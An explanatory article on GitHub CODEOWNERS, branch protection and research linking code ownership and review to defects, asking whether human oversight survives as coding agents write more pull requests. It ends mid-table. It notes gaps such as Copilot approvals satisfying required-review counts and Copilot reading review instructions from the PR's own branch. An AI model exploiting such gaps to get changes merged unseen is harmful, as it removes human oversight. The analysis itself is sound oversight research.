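# Code ownership and human oversight as coding agents multiply

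## What is code ownership, and how does it put a person in front of a change?

Code ownership means making particular people responsible for each part of a software project. In many projects, owners review proposed changes to their part, and in some, a change cannot be merged until an owner approves it. The practice developed when people wrote nearly all code. AI systems now draft a large share of it, so it is no longer obvious that an owner's approval means a person has examined and understood the change.

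### From a task to a merged change

A project keeps its files in a repository, a shared store that also records every past change, who made it and when. Developers normally work on a branch, a parallel copy of the files, instead of editing the shared version directly. They then open a pull request (PR), which proposes a set of code changes for others to review. The PR's page shows line by line what the change removes and adds. Reviewers read it, comment, ask for corrections and eventually approve or decline the change. Merging the PR makes the change part of the shared codebase. In a company, the reviewers are usually colleagues, while in an open-source project a maintainer, who is often unpaid, makes the decision.

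A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs tests and proposes changes to a codebase with little step-by-step direction. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agent-written code after it merges, recounts that the first AI coding assistants only suggested the next few lines inside a programmer's editor, and the programmer accepted, altered or rejected each suggestion. With an agent, a person describes a task, perhaps by pointing to a bug report. The agent searches the repository for the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. When the tests pass, or when it stops trying, it puts the result on a branch and opens a PR.

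Some agents run on a developer's own computer and submit work through that developer's account, so the PR can look like any other. Others run on a server and appear as the PR's author. GitHub, the largest host of repositories, sells one called Copilot cloud agent, which requests a review from the person who assigned the task when it finishes. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the agent's changes do not automatically trigger the project's workflows, the scripts that build and test the software and may have access to passwords and keys. By default, a person must first look over the changes and press a button, although a project can turn that step off.

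In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of all PRs on GitHub, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes's *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which draws on GitHub's annual platform report, *Octoverse* (2026). This figure includes PRs that people heavily rewrote afterwards, so it is a slightly looser measure than the share of agent-written PRs, meaning those whose code mostly came from an agent.

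### Who wrote it, and who answers for it

"Owner" has two meanings in software, and a file can have a different owner under each. A contribution-based owner is a developer who wrote a large enough share of a file or component. Researchers identify this person from the repository's history by counting changes or lines. Most studies linking ownership to the number of software defects use this meaning. A designated owner is a person or team listed in a configuration file as responsible for certain files, whether or not they wrote any of the code in them.

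The two often coincide, since teams tend to name the people who built a thing. They differ when the author of a payment module moves to another department but the file still names her, or when a manager assigns the module to a team that inherited it last month. GitHub defines code owners as the people or teams *responsible* for code, while the help text of its competitor GitLab, *Code Owners*, describes the feature as a way to define who has *expertise* in parts of a codebase. Neither definition includes a test of what the owner knows. On GitHub, owners need write access, meaning permission to change the repository.

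### How GitHub routes a change

Owner routing means sending each change to the owners of the files it touches, with or without requiring their approval. GitHub has offered it since July 2017, when its *Introducing code owners* (2017) announced a plain text file named CODEOWNERS. Google and the Linux kernel use similar files. Google's OWNERS files sit in the directories they cover, and the kernel's MAINTAINERS file lists whom to send patches to for each subsystem.

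Each line of a CODEOWNERS file gives a pattern, followed by the owners of the files that match it. The pattern `*` matches every file, `*.js` matches every JavaScript file, and `/docs/` matches everything in the top-level `docs` directory. GitHub's *About code owners* describes the current behaviour in detail.

1. Someone opens a PR. GitHub reads the CODEOWNERS file on the base branch, the branch that the PR would modify. A PR therefore cannot pick its own reviewers by editing the file.
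2. For each changed file GitHub looks for matching lines. If several match, the last one in the file wins outright, and owners on the earlier lines get no request.
3. GitHub automatically requests a review from the owners it has found.
4. If an administrator has turned on "Require review from Code Owners" for the base branch, GitHub blocks the merge until an owner approves. This is a separate setting. Without it, the request is only a notification, and an owner who ignores it holds nothing up.

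The setting is one of GitHub's branch protection controls. Another requires a certain number of approvals, which can come from anyone with write access, whether or not they own the code. So a project can have a thorough CODEOWNERS file and still let changes merge with approval from someone who isn't listed in it.

Even compulsory review by code owners has limits. Where a line lists several owners, one approval is enough, so adding names to a line makes it easier to get a change through. A project that wants, say, two approvals from its security team for certain folders has to use a different control, the required reviewer rule, which GitHub made available to all projects in February (*Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). Draft PRs, which are for unfinished work, trigger no review request until someone marks them ready. A line can also give a path with no owner, which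 cancels any earlier match and lets any user with write access approve changes there.

A CODEOWNERS file can fail to assign the intended owners. GitHub skips any line with a syntax error. It also assigns no owner if the name on a line belongs to nobody or to someone without write access, which happens when an employee leaves and nobody updates the file. If two owners of the same pattern are listed on separate lines, GitHub uses only the lower line. The CODEOWNERS file itself also needs an owner. Otherwise, anyone with write access could approve a PR that deletes a line from it, and from the next PR onward GitHub would not notify the former owner about changes to the files that line covered.

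### Whose approval counts

All of this assumes that a person gives the approval. GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot code review, could only comment until 1 September 2026, when GitHub announced that Copilot can also submit an approval that counts toward the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can allow it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to chosen file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

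In its guide to Copilot's reviewer, GitHub states that an approval from Copilot satisfies the required-approval rule just as a teammate's would, but not whether it can also satisfy the code-owner requirement. If it cannot, a project that requires owner review still needs a person to approve every change to an owned path, while a project that only requires a certain number of approvals may have no human reviewer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, made this point for companies that have promised a customer or an auditor that two people see every change, since the rule only counts approvals and these can now come from a machine. He also noted that Copilot's review skips dependency files, which list the outside packages a project relies on and are a common route for attacks through tampered packages.

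GitHub reads the list of code owners from the base branch, so a PR cannot change the list that applies to it. Copilot, however, reads a project's review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so an agent-written PR could alter the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it. GitHub (2026) announced that, since late August, Copilot can automatically review PRs from bots, including those from its own cloud agent.

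Other companies sell the same arrangement. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a tool in public beta that checks each PR against a project's policy on who must approve what. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation, *Claude Approvals*, that this leaves gaps. Claude's approval can count as the one approval a GitHub rule requires, and under some policies a bot's PR can merge without any person looking at it.

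GitHub is stricter about the person who launched the agent. A developer who asks Copilot to create a PR can approve it, but that approval does not count toward the required number, so someone else must also approve. This is similar to the rule for human authors, who cannot approve their own PRs. The restriction matters only in projects that require approvals.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's repository has this CODEOWNERS file in its `.github` directory:

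```
*            @acme/core
*.py         @ines
/billing/    @priya @tom
/docs/
```

Jonas, a developer who is not listed in the file, asks a coding agent on his computer to add partial refunds. The agent changes three files, and Jonas opens the pull request from his own account. The project has turned on required review by code owners.

| Changed file | Lines that match | Who gets a request | Owner approval needed |
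| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `billing/invoice.py` | 1, 2, 3 | Priya and Tom | Priya or Tom |
| `reports/monthly.py` | 1, 2 | Ines | Ines |
| `docs/refunds.md` | 1, 4 | nobody | none |

Ines owns Python files in general but not the billing file, because the third line comes after hers and overrides it. The core team gets no review request. The PR can merge once Ines and one of the two billing owners have approved it. Nobody has to read the page on refunds, even though customers may rely on it, because GitHub records an approval for the PR as a whole. The approvals for the two Python files therefore allow the documentation change to merge too.

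The same file gives much weaker protection under other settings. If owner review is optional and one approval is required, the three review requests still go out, but approval from any colleague with write access is enough to merge the PR. If the administrators have also enabled Copilot's approvals for these paths, Copilot can supply that approval, and the PR can merge without anyone except Jonas having read it. If no approvals are required, Jonas can merge before anyone responds.

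Now suppose Tom had given the task to Copilot cloud agent. He is an owner of the billing code, but his approval would not count toward the required number. It would make sense for Priya to have to review the change. However, GitHub describes the exclusion only in terms of the number, and if only one approval is required, Ines's could be enough. Tom's approval might still satisfy the owner requirement for the billing file, so a team should test whether it does before relying on the answer.

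The first line of the CODEOWNERS file makes the core team the owner of the file itself. GitHub also accepts the file in the `docs` directory, but if the company had put it there, the fourth line would have left it with no owner.

### Four conditions for oversight

A person has real oversight of a change only if they see it before it merges, know the code it touches, have time to examine it, and can stop it. For example, an expert with the power to block changes can't catch a fault in one she never opened, and a reviewer with plenty of time may still miss a fault in a system he has never worked on.

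Much of the appeal of owner routing is that it is meant to do four things at once. The automatic review request puts the change in front of someone. Owners are supposed to be chosen because they know the files. Dividing the repository by path gives each owner only some of the changes, in theory few enough to read carefully. Because the owner's approval is required, the owner can also refuse the change.

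GitHub enforces only part of this. When owner review is required, it reliably requests a review and blocks the merge until an owner approves, for every path with a valid owner. It cannot detect whether the owner opened the files before approving, and how often owners take part at all has to be measured. It also relies on whoever wrote the CODEOWNERS file to have chosen owners who know the code. GitHub has no way to ensure that owners have time to review, and nothing in the file limits how many requests they receive in a week. Projects could mostly do without such a limit while people wrote the changes, because a change that takes an hour to read had commonly taken someone a day or more to write. The number of requests therefore stayed roughly in proportion to the number of colleagues available to answer them.

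## What links ownership and review to software quality?

Owner routing is based on the belief that code breaks less often when people who know it write or check the changes. Since about 2010, researchers have tested that belief on large projects by comparing who changed each part of the software with how many bugs it turned out to have. Most studied contribution-based owners, the people who wrote much of the code. A smaller group studied review, which owner routing directly controls.

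### How to measure ownership

The best-known study, *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011), covers Windows Vista and Windows 7. Windows is made up of binaries, which are compiled files such as programs, shared libraries and drivers. For each binary, the researchers calculated each developer's share of the commits, the sets of changes recorded in a repository. A minor contributor made less than 5% of the commits to a binary, and a major contributor made more. The top owner's share is the percentage made by the most active developer.

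In a hypothetical component with 100 commits, one developer made 62, a second made 30, and eight others made one each. The right-hand column below shows what would change if the second developer had also made those last eight.

| Measure | Eight others made one commit each | Second developer made all eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top owner's share | 62% | 62% |
| Major contributors | 2 | 2 |
| Minor contributors | 8 | 0 |
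| All contributors | 10 | 2 |

The top owner's share is the same for a component that two people look after and one that eight near-strangers have also edited. Only the number of minor contributors distinguishes them.

The 5% threshold is arbitrary, but Bird and colleagues got similar results with thresholds from 2% to 10%. Any threshold in that range also gives eight minor contributors in the example.

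A more serious weakness of counting commits is that a one-word correction counts as much as a thousand new lines. If one of the eight had added half of the component's code in a single commit, she would still be a minor contributor. *Code Ownership* (2024) contrasts this commit-based measure with a line-based one, which measures the share of the code each developer wrote. By that measure, she would be one of the main owners. Researchers have used both, so two papers on "ownership" may rank the same people differently.

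### Windows Vista and Windows 7

Bird and colleagues suspected that code suffers when many people contribute a little and nobody is clearly in charge, because developers misunderstand each other, pursue different goals and build parts that don't quite fit together. They also had a practical reason to study ownership, since a manager can't do much about the size of an operating system but can decide who is allowed to change which code.

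In both versions of Windows, binaries with more minor contributors had more faults found before release and more failures after it, while those whose top owner had a higher share had fewer of both. The number of minor contributors was more strongly linked to these problems than the top owner's share was, as *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (2025) notes in its survey of this research.

A large, complicated binary that changes often will have more bugs and more contributors, whatever the effect of ownership. Bird and colleagues therefore used multiple regression, which estimates how much each factor adds once the others are in the model. They began with size, complexity and churn (the amount of code added, changed or removed), then added the ownership measures. The models that included ownership explained the bug counts better. According to *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve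 Issues* (2023), the number of minor contributors still had a strong link with defects after these controls.

The Windows team also removed minor contributions from the data for an existing method that predicts defects from who had worked on what. The predictions became much worse, so small, occasional edits evidently held a good deal of the information about where bugs would appear.

The people making those edits were not generally novices. *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (2023) recounts that a minor contributor to one component was often a major contributor to another that shared a dependency with it. For example, a capable programmer who maintains a printing dialog might fix a fault in the graphics library that the dialog uses, without knowing what else relies on the line she is changing.

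Bird and colleagues recommended reviewing minor contributors' changes more carefully and having those contributors discuss them with a developer who has contributed more to the component. Owner routing is based on a similar idea, but their owner had written much of the code, whereas GitHub sends the review request to whoever is listed as an owner.

### Seven Java projects, then seven in six languages

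Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (2014), hoped to extend the Windows result into a general "ownership law" that projects should avoid minor contributors. They counted the bugs found after release in seven open-source Java projects. Java has no close equivalent of a Windows binary, so they analyzed files and packages, which are groups of related files, separately. They measured ownership over two periods, the latest release cycle and the project's whole history.

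They used rank correlation, which compares the order of the packages by number of minor contributors with their order by number of bugs. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They then calculated a partial correlation, which shows how much of the link remains after allowing for size. These are the results for packages over the latest release cycle.

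| Project | Minor contributors and bugs | Size and bugs | Minor contributors and bugs, allowing for size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eclipse Equinox | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Eclipse JDT | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Eclipse PDE | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Ant | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Camel | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Log4J | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.31 (not significant) |
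| Lucene | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

All seven projects show the pattern from Windows to some degree, but much of it disappears when packages of similar size are compared, and only three projects keep a statistically significant link. Counting lines of code does at least as well as counting minor contributors in every project except Ant.

The top owner's share was even less reliable, because its link to bugs could reverse depending on the period measured. In Equinox, Foucault and colleagues found that a higher share went with more bugs when they measured ownership over the latest release cycle (a correlation of 0.60) but with fewer when they used the whole history (−0.49).

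The team repeated the work with better data in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015). They chose seven projects in six languages, including Rails, jQuery and Ansible, and sorted bug fixes from other changes by hand. This time they found a relationship between ownership and bugs. But in a model with all the measures, ownership contributed little compared with the number of lines, recent changes and developers. A project that already tracks those three learns little more from ownership figures.

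### Four Microsoft products

In *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (2015), Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka studied six releases across Microsoft's Office, Office365, Exchange and Windows. They measured ownership for individual source files and directories because they thought binaries were too large to be useful. A team can't restructure Windows just to give each binary a single owner, and a binary with dozens of contributors may consist of files that each have only one.

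Most files had only one or two contributors in a release, so for these smaller units the researchers used a different threshold and counted anyone with less than 50% of the changes as a minor contributor. Under that rule, the component with 100 commits would have nine minor contributors, because the developer who made 30 commits would also count as one. The researchers also excluded bug fixes when calculating ownership because they reasoned that fixing code shows less about who owns it than developing it does. Including the fixes made little difference.

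The correlations had the same direction as in the earlier Windows study. For files, the correlation between the number of minor contributors and the number of bug fixes was between 0.26 and 0.50, depending on the product and release. For directories, the correlation between the percentage of minor contributors and the number of bug fixes was between 0.51 and 0.69. Files in which nobody made at least half the changes averaged six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner.

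Greiler and colleagues then trained a model that used only ownership measures to identify files and directories with at least one bug fix. Precision is the share of flagged items that had a bug, and recall is the share of buggy items that the model flagged.

| Unit | Median precision | Median recall | For every 100 buggy items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directories | 0.76 | 0.60 | finds 60, with about 19 false alarms |
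| Files changed at least twice | 0.74 | 0.38 | finds 38, with about 13 false alarms |

With files changed only once included, recall ranged from 0.21 in Office to 0.53 in Office365. A model based only on the number of edits to each item did far worse, with a precision of 0.19, so the ownership measures were not simply a proxy for how often the code changed. They still missed most buggy files, many of which had a clear owner.

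### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from applying the 5% threshold for minor contributors to individual files. One commit is less than 5% of a file's changes only if the file has more than 20 commits, and few files receive that many in a release. Foucault and colleagues kept the threshold for files in 2014, so many of their files could not have a minor contributor, which Greiler and colleagues criticised. The threshold does not explain the results for packages, which are large enough to have minor contributors but whose correlations still shrank after the adjustment for size.

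The 2014 data had another flaw, which Foucault and colleagues pointed out a year later. Subversion, an older system for storing code, recorded who entered a change into the repository but not who wrote it. When an outsider without write access sent a patch, a core developer entered it under her own name. If 15 outsiders each fixed one thing, the history would show one busy core developer and none of the minor contributors the study was trying to count. In 2015 the team used only projects that kept their code in Git, which records both names, and the relationship with bugs appeared.

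The two groups also judged their correlations by different standards. In their 2014 study, Foucault and colleagues counted a correlation as meaningful only above 0.5. Greiler and colleagues reported an average of 0.39 for files and called it a medium to strong effect, partly because their samples were so large that chance was an unlikely explanation. Most of their file results would have fallen short of the 2014 threshold. They also did not adjust the file correlations for file length, so they left the 2014 study's strongest point unanswered.

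The way a project works probably matters as well. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper by the Microsoft group behind the Windows 7 study, compared Vista with two open-source projects, the Eclipse programming environment and the Firefox browser. It found the strongest link between ownership and bugs in Vista, a weaker one in Eclipse and the weakest in Firefox. It suggested that the more a project works in an open-source style, the more team size matters and the less ownership does. Company size or custom may matter too. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis at the company Brightsquid and did not find that more minor contributors meant lower quality.

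Team size is a plausible rival explanation even at Microsoft. Of all the file measures Greiler and colleagues tested, the number of contributors best identified buggy files. They also cite a study of Linux by Meneely and Williams, which found that files changed by more than nine developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw. If the number of contributors is what matters, giving each file an owner may not help much if just as many people still edit it.

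Some of the apparent contradictions arise because researchers ask different questions. Rahman and Devanbu traced bugs to individual lines and found that faulty code tended to come from a single developer. Foucault and colleagues cite this as evidence for shared ownership, while other researchers cite it as evidence that faulty code comes from people with low ownership. Both can be true, because one person may write all of a faulty passage and almost nothing else in the file.

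### Would imposing ownership reduce defects?

None of these studies shows that it would, because they are observational. Researchers looked at how people had already divided up the work. They did not assign owners to a random half of the components and compare the number of bugs in each half.

Having many dependents may explain both a component's minor contributors and its bugs. If 40 other components depend on a library, their developers will edit it. The library also has more ways to fail and more people to notice when it does. The Windows team's finding about where minor contributors came from fits this explanation. Controlling for size, churn and complexity doesn't rule it out, because a short, simple file can have many dependents.

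Greiler and colleagues interviewed six Office engineers, who explained that files with weak ownership had several contributors because one team was handing them over to another, someone was restructuring old code, or the design forced several teams to edit the same place. A handover or restructuring can introduce bugs no matter who owns the file, and naming one owner for a file that mixes three teams' work doesn't fix the bad design.

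Office also shows that policy does not always determine who writes the code. Its managers discouraged strong ownership and encouraged engineers to move around. Yet in almost 75% of the files in the Office products, one person had made nearly all of a release's commits, a higher concentration than in Windows or Exchange. Conversely, a company could name an owner for every file without changing who edits it.

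These correlations do not guarantee that restricting who can edit code will improve its quality. In the Windows study, Bird and colleagues removed data from a prediction method, which changed the accuracy of its predictions. Greiler and colleagues describe the study as showing that removing contributions from people with little expertise can improve software quality, but Bird and colleagues did not stop anyone from editing Windows. If they had, the developer with the printing problem would have had to wait for the graphics team to fix it or work around the fault in her own code, which might have been worse.

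Greiler and colleagues warn teams against enforcing strong ownership without understanding its effects, because it prevents knowledge from spreading, and developers find it hard to understand and contribute to code they haven't worked on. The Office engineers worried about files that they were surprised to see several people changing, not files that several people shared on purpose. For code where nobody is clearly accountable, the researchers suggest assigning an owner who would hear about changes, for example through code review, but would not have to be the only person allowed to edit it. Where that is impractical, they suggest treating weak ownership as a sign that a change needs more careful review and testing.

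That is a reasonable case for owner routing. But naming Priya as the owner of the billing code in the earlier example only sends her the review requests. It doesn't change how much of the code she has written, so the benefit depends on what review by someone like her achieves.

### Do reviewed components have fewer defects?

Review coverage is the share of changes reviewed by at least one person other than the author. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) compared it with bugs in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They also measured participation, or how involved reviewers were in the discussion. They expected review to achieve little if people approved changes without discussing them.

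All three projects used Gerrit, a review tool in which people comment on a change and give it a positive or negative score. A project can require a positive score before Gerrit merges a change. Gerrit also puts an identifier in each merged change, which let the researchers match changes with their reviews. They started with five projects but dropped Android and LibreOffice, where they could link only 2% and 14% of changes to a review.

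| Release | Changes with a review | Components with a defect after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qt 5.0 | 10,003 of 10,163 (98%) | 254 of 1,339 |
| Qt 5.1 | 6,795 of 7,106 (96%) | 187 of 1,337 |
| VTK 5.10 | 554 of 1,431 (39%) | 15 of 170 |
| ITK 4.3 | 344 of 352 (98%) | 24 of 218 |

They treated each directory as a component and counted the bugs that developers fixed there in the six months after release. Their regression models controlled for size, complexity, earlier bugs, churn and how widely changes were scattered across files. They also considered the ownership measures from the Windows study, so a link between review and bugs should not merely reflect the number of minor contributors.

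Low review coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component, and low review participation with up to five. These are the models' largest estimates, so the difference would be smaller for a typical component. They are still large for software in which most components had no recorded defects.

Higher review coverage was associated with fewer defects in all four releases, but it added significantly to the explanation of defects in only two. One reason may be that Qt and ITK had very little unreviewed code to compare with the rest. VTK had plenty, but only 15 defective components. Coverage also counts a human approval with no written comment the same as a careful reading. The larger estimate for participation suggests that what reviewers do matters more than whether a review was recorded.

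This is still a correlation. A component with lively reviews may have more committed developers, who also write better tests. But reviewers tend to argue most about changes that look dangerous, which would probably bias the models toward linking discussion with more defects. The models still linked it with fewer defects, which makes the result a little more convincing than a bare association.

*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the study, added reviewers' expertise in the part of the software they were reviewing, which was also significantly linked to quality. This is the closest early review research comes to giving a reason to send a change to its owner rather than to any free colleague.

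### Counting review as ownership

If reviewing code both requires and builds knowledge of it, a measure based only on writing code will miss some of the people who know a component best, such as a senior developer who writes little of the code but reviews nearly all of it. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, therefore measured both writing and reviewing in two releases of Qt and four of OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. They included only modules in which every change had been reviewed, so that unreviewed code could not distort the comparison.

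Their review measure works much like the share of commits. If *C* is the number of changes to a module and *R* is the number of people who reviewed a particular change, then each reviewer of that change gets 1/*R* of the credit for it:

review share = (sum of 1/*R* over the changes a person reviewed) ÷ *C*

In the component with 100 commits, one of the eight people who made a single commit might also have reviewed 40 of the changes, each with one other reviewer. She gets half the credit for each, or 20 in total, so her review share is 20%. At the same 5% threshold, she is a minor author but a major reviewer. Another of the eight might have reviewed two changes alone, which gives him a review share of 2% and makes him minor in both roles. The Windows study measured ownership only by commits, so it would not have distinguished between them.

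People like the first developer were common. Between 13% and 58% of minor authors were major reviewers, depending on the release, with the higher figures in Qt. Between 67% and 86% of the people involved in a module had reviewed changes to it but written none. In Qt, the listed core developers had written no changes in just over half of the modules, but they had reviewed changes in at least 92% of them.

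Compared with clean modules, modules with a defect after release had a larger proportion of people who were minor both as authors and as reviewers. The researchers measured the gap with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen defective module has a larger proportion of such people than a randomly chosen clean one, minus the probability that it has a smaller proportion. By convention, a delta of 0.474 or more is a large effect. The gap was large in five of the six releases and medium in the other. Clean modules had more people who wrote little but reviewed a lot, and this difference was also medium or large in every release.

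Thongtanunam and colleagues then built models to distinguish defective modules from clean ones, controlling for size, churn and how changes were spread across files. The models ranked a randomly chosen defective module above a randomly chosen clean one 81% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The proportion of people with little experience of either kind accounted for 46% of the models' explanatory power in Qt 5.0 and 42% in Qt 5.1. In OpenStack it accounted for 10% to 32%, and its contribution was not statistically significant in one of the four releases.

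The number of contributors correlated so closely with the proportion of inexperienced ones that the researchers had to drop the number from their models. Their result therefore can't fully separate the effect of inexperience from the effect of having many people involved, and the Microsoft studies have the same limitation. The researchers also counted anyone who left a single review comment as a reviewer, however trivial the comment. Giving more credit to people who wrote more comments led to similar results, but that method would also give a lot of credit for many trivial comments, such as remarks about spacing.

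Even so, this is the best support here for designating owners who wrote none of the code, as GitHub allows. Such an owner may still know the code well if she has reviewed changes to it for some time. Someone listed as an owner only last month has no such record. The researchers advise checking changes more closely when they come from people who have neither written nor reviewed much of a module. They also advise against treating a module as risky merely because its regular reviewers write little code.

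### What the studies take for granted

All of these studies assume that people learn something about the code by writing a change. Greiler and colleagues give this as their reason for counting commits and ignoring their length, since an engineer has to know about a file to change it at all. The assumption was only loosely true even before coding agents. Thongtanunam and colleagues mention work by Fritz and others in which authorship was not strongly associated with knowledge of a module. Coding agents weaken the assumption further, because a commit that an agent wrote can raise the ownership share of a developer who has never read the file.

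The review studies depend on a similar assumption, that a written comment means someone read the change and learned more about the code. They also come from projects that took review seriously. McIntosh and colleagues chose projects that reviewed a large part of their changes, and Thongtanunam and colleagues required full coverage. The studies address three of the four conditions for oversight, which are whether anyone saw the change, whether the reviewers knew the code and, through participation, how closely they looked. Gerrit provided the fourth, the power to stop a change, and neither team tested what happens without that power.

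Reviewers' workloads were also modest. Qt 5.0 had 358 reviewers for its 10,003 reviewed changes, or about 28 each if every change had only one reviewer. On the same assumption, ITK's 37 reviewers had 344 changes, or about nine each. People wrote those changes at human speed, and with 435 authors in Qt 5.0 and 41 in ITK, there was nearly one reviewer for every author. None of the studies followed a project as the number of changes per reviewer doubled or tripled, so they provide no estimate of how many of those additional defects would appear if the same 358 people had 30,000 changes to read.

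## Do named owners review the changes to their files?

An owner's knowledge of the code helps only if the owner takes part in the review. The defect studies can't show how often that happens, because they didn't look at who the project had named as owner. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) is the first large study of designated owners on GitHub. Its revised version reverses some of the original findings.

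### Short files that cover nearly everything or very little

Lulla and colleagues found a CODEOWNERS file in only 675 (6.75%) of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and 30 of those files had syntax or path errors. The median project with a file had 2,394 PRs and 204 contributors, compared with 621 and 135 in a random sample of projects without one.

The median CODEOWNERS file had two rules, and 40% of the files had only one. The most common pattern was the catch-all `*`, which appeared in 410 of the 645 valid files and was the only rule in 244. As a result, most projects had owners for either at least 90% of their files or at most 10%.

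The researchers conclude that projects mainly use CODEOWNERS to protect build scripts, licences and documentation. That may be true where coverage is low, but `/.github/`, the most common pattern for such files, appeared in only 7% of the CODEOWNERS files, while `*`, which matches every file, appeared in 64%. A single `*` rule also doesn't divide the review work, because the same people get a request for every change.

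To study reviews more closely, the researchers excluded inactive projects and those that weren't really software, such as tutorials. They randomly selected 222 of the remaining 562 projects and collected 844,492 PRs from them.

### How often owners take part

Lulla and colleagues count a PR as adhering to CODEOWNERS if a designated owner reviewed, approved or merged it. They examined one merged PR from each of 81 high-coverage and 81 low-coverage projects. The PR adhered in 34 of the high-coverage projects (42%) and 31 of the low-coverage ones (38%). With so few PRs, either figure could easily be ten points off, so the difference between them means little.

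Counting merges can overstate how often owners review changes, because an owner can merge a change without reading it. In the high-coverage group, owners merged 32 of the 81 PRs but reviewed only 21. Since an approval on GitHub is a kind of review, about 13 of the 34 adhering PRs seem to have qualified only because an owner merged them. The whole PR also counts as adhering if only one owner reviews or merges it. In the earlier refund example, a review from Ines would be enough even if neither billing owner had looked at the PR.

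The paper also gives an adherence rate of 19% for the full dataset, but this is a share of all PRs, including those that touched no owned file and so needed no owner's review. In low-coverage projects, only 11% of PRs touched an owned file, compared with 93% in high-coverage projects. The researchers therefore also calculated owners' involvement for only the PRs that touched an owned file.

| What an owner did | All PRs, low coverage | All PRs, high coverage | PRs touching an owned file, low coverage | PRs touching an owned file, high coverage |
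| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed | 2.6% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Approved | 2.0% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 23.4% |
| Merged | 2.0% | 21.4% | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Wrote the PR | 1.9% | 14.6% | 17.2% | 15.8% |

On that basis the two groups look much the same, and owners reviewed about a quarter of the changes to owned files.

Even that figure is too low, because GitHub hides the membership of private teams from outsiders. If a file belongs to `@acme/core` and a team member reviews a change to it, the researchers can't tell that the reviewer is an owner, so they record no owner involvement. The first version of the paper described team-only ownership as a small minority of cases. In the revised version, two thirds of the eligible PRs touched only team-owned files, so the researchers could not have detected owner involvement in most of the PRs they checked.

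A better estimate comes from 120 projects that each had at least ten PRs naming an individual owner. In the median project, an owner approved 41% of those PRs. Owners may have written some of the rest, since GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own PRs and many projects name only one owner. But I doubt this explains most of the missing approvals, because owners wrote only about one in six of the PRs that touched owned files.

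### Requested or required

None of these rates measures compliance with a rule, because Lulla and colleagues couldn't tell which projects required an owner's approval and which only requested a review. Only administrators can see a project's branch protection settings. GitHub's newer rulesets are public, but they date from 2023 and show only the current state.

A low rate of owner approval breaks no rule where the review is optional, but where it is compulsory, a low rate would mean that administrators were bypassing the requirement or that the researchers had missed some of the owners. In 15 of the 120 projects, owners approved at least 90% of the PRs. A requirement would produce a rate that high, though a diligent team could also reach it voluntarily. The median project's rate was 41%, so it probably did not enforce owner approval for most of the period.

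Requiring owners to approve changes to their files would bring the review rate close to 100%, but it wouldn't show that anyone had examined the changes. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where every merge needed an approval, but nobody could tell from GitHub's records whether a person had decided to approve.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Feature and driver maintainers* requires maintainers to review every patch, or proposed change, that touches only their drivers, however trivial it is. Reviewers elsewhere in the kernel struggle to keep up. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,633 patches sent to the kernel's memory management mailing list in 2024. Maintainers replied to 23.2% of them, and 53.2% received no review from anyone. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from GitHub, because they cover submitted patches,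 many of which may never have merged, and one reply can deal with a whole series. Lin and colleagues blame a shortage of experts, since many developers lack the confidence to review complex patches outside their own area.

### What changed after adoption

Comparing owners' activity before and after a project adopts CODEOWNERS could be misleading, because their activity may already have been rising. Lulla and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one straight line to the period before adoption and another to the period after, then looks for a break where they meet. In simplified form, the model is:

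activity = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *t* × *D*

Here *t* is the time since adoption, and *D* is 0 before adoption and 1 after it. The trend before adoption is *b*, the jump at adoption is *c*, and the change in the trend is *d*. Time is measured from each project's own adoption date, so an event that affects all of GitHub on one day shouldn't look like an effect of adoption.

Designated owners' review activity, which includes comments as well as formal reviews, jumped by 2,686 actions per half-month around adoption. These owners had averaged about 5,200 actions per half-month over the previous year. A jump that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time if nothing had changed. The trend went from a fall of 32 a month to a rise of 109, but neither slope was statistically distinguishable from zero, so there is no clear sign that activity kept growing after adoption.

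The projects also had more PRs to review in the year after adoption (118,254) than in the year before (93,059). The next table therefore divides the paper's totals for review actions by the number of PRs. It covers 139 projects, and people who were both kinds of owner count as designated owners.

| Who acted | Review actions per PR, before | Review actions per PR, after | Share of approvals and merges, before | Share of approvals and merges, after |
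| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
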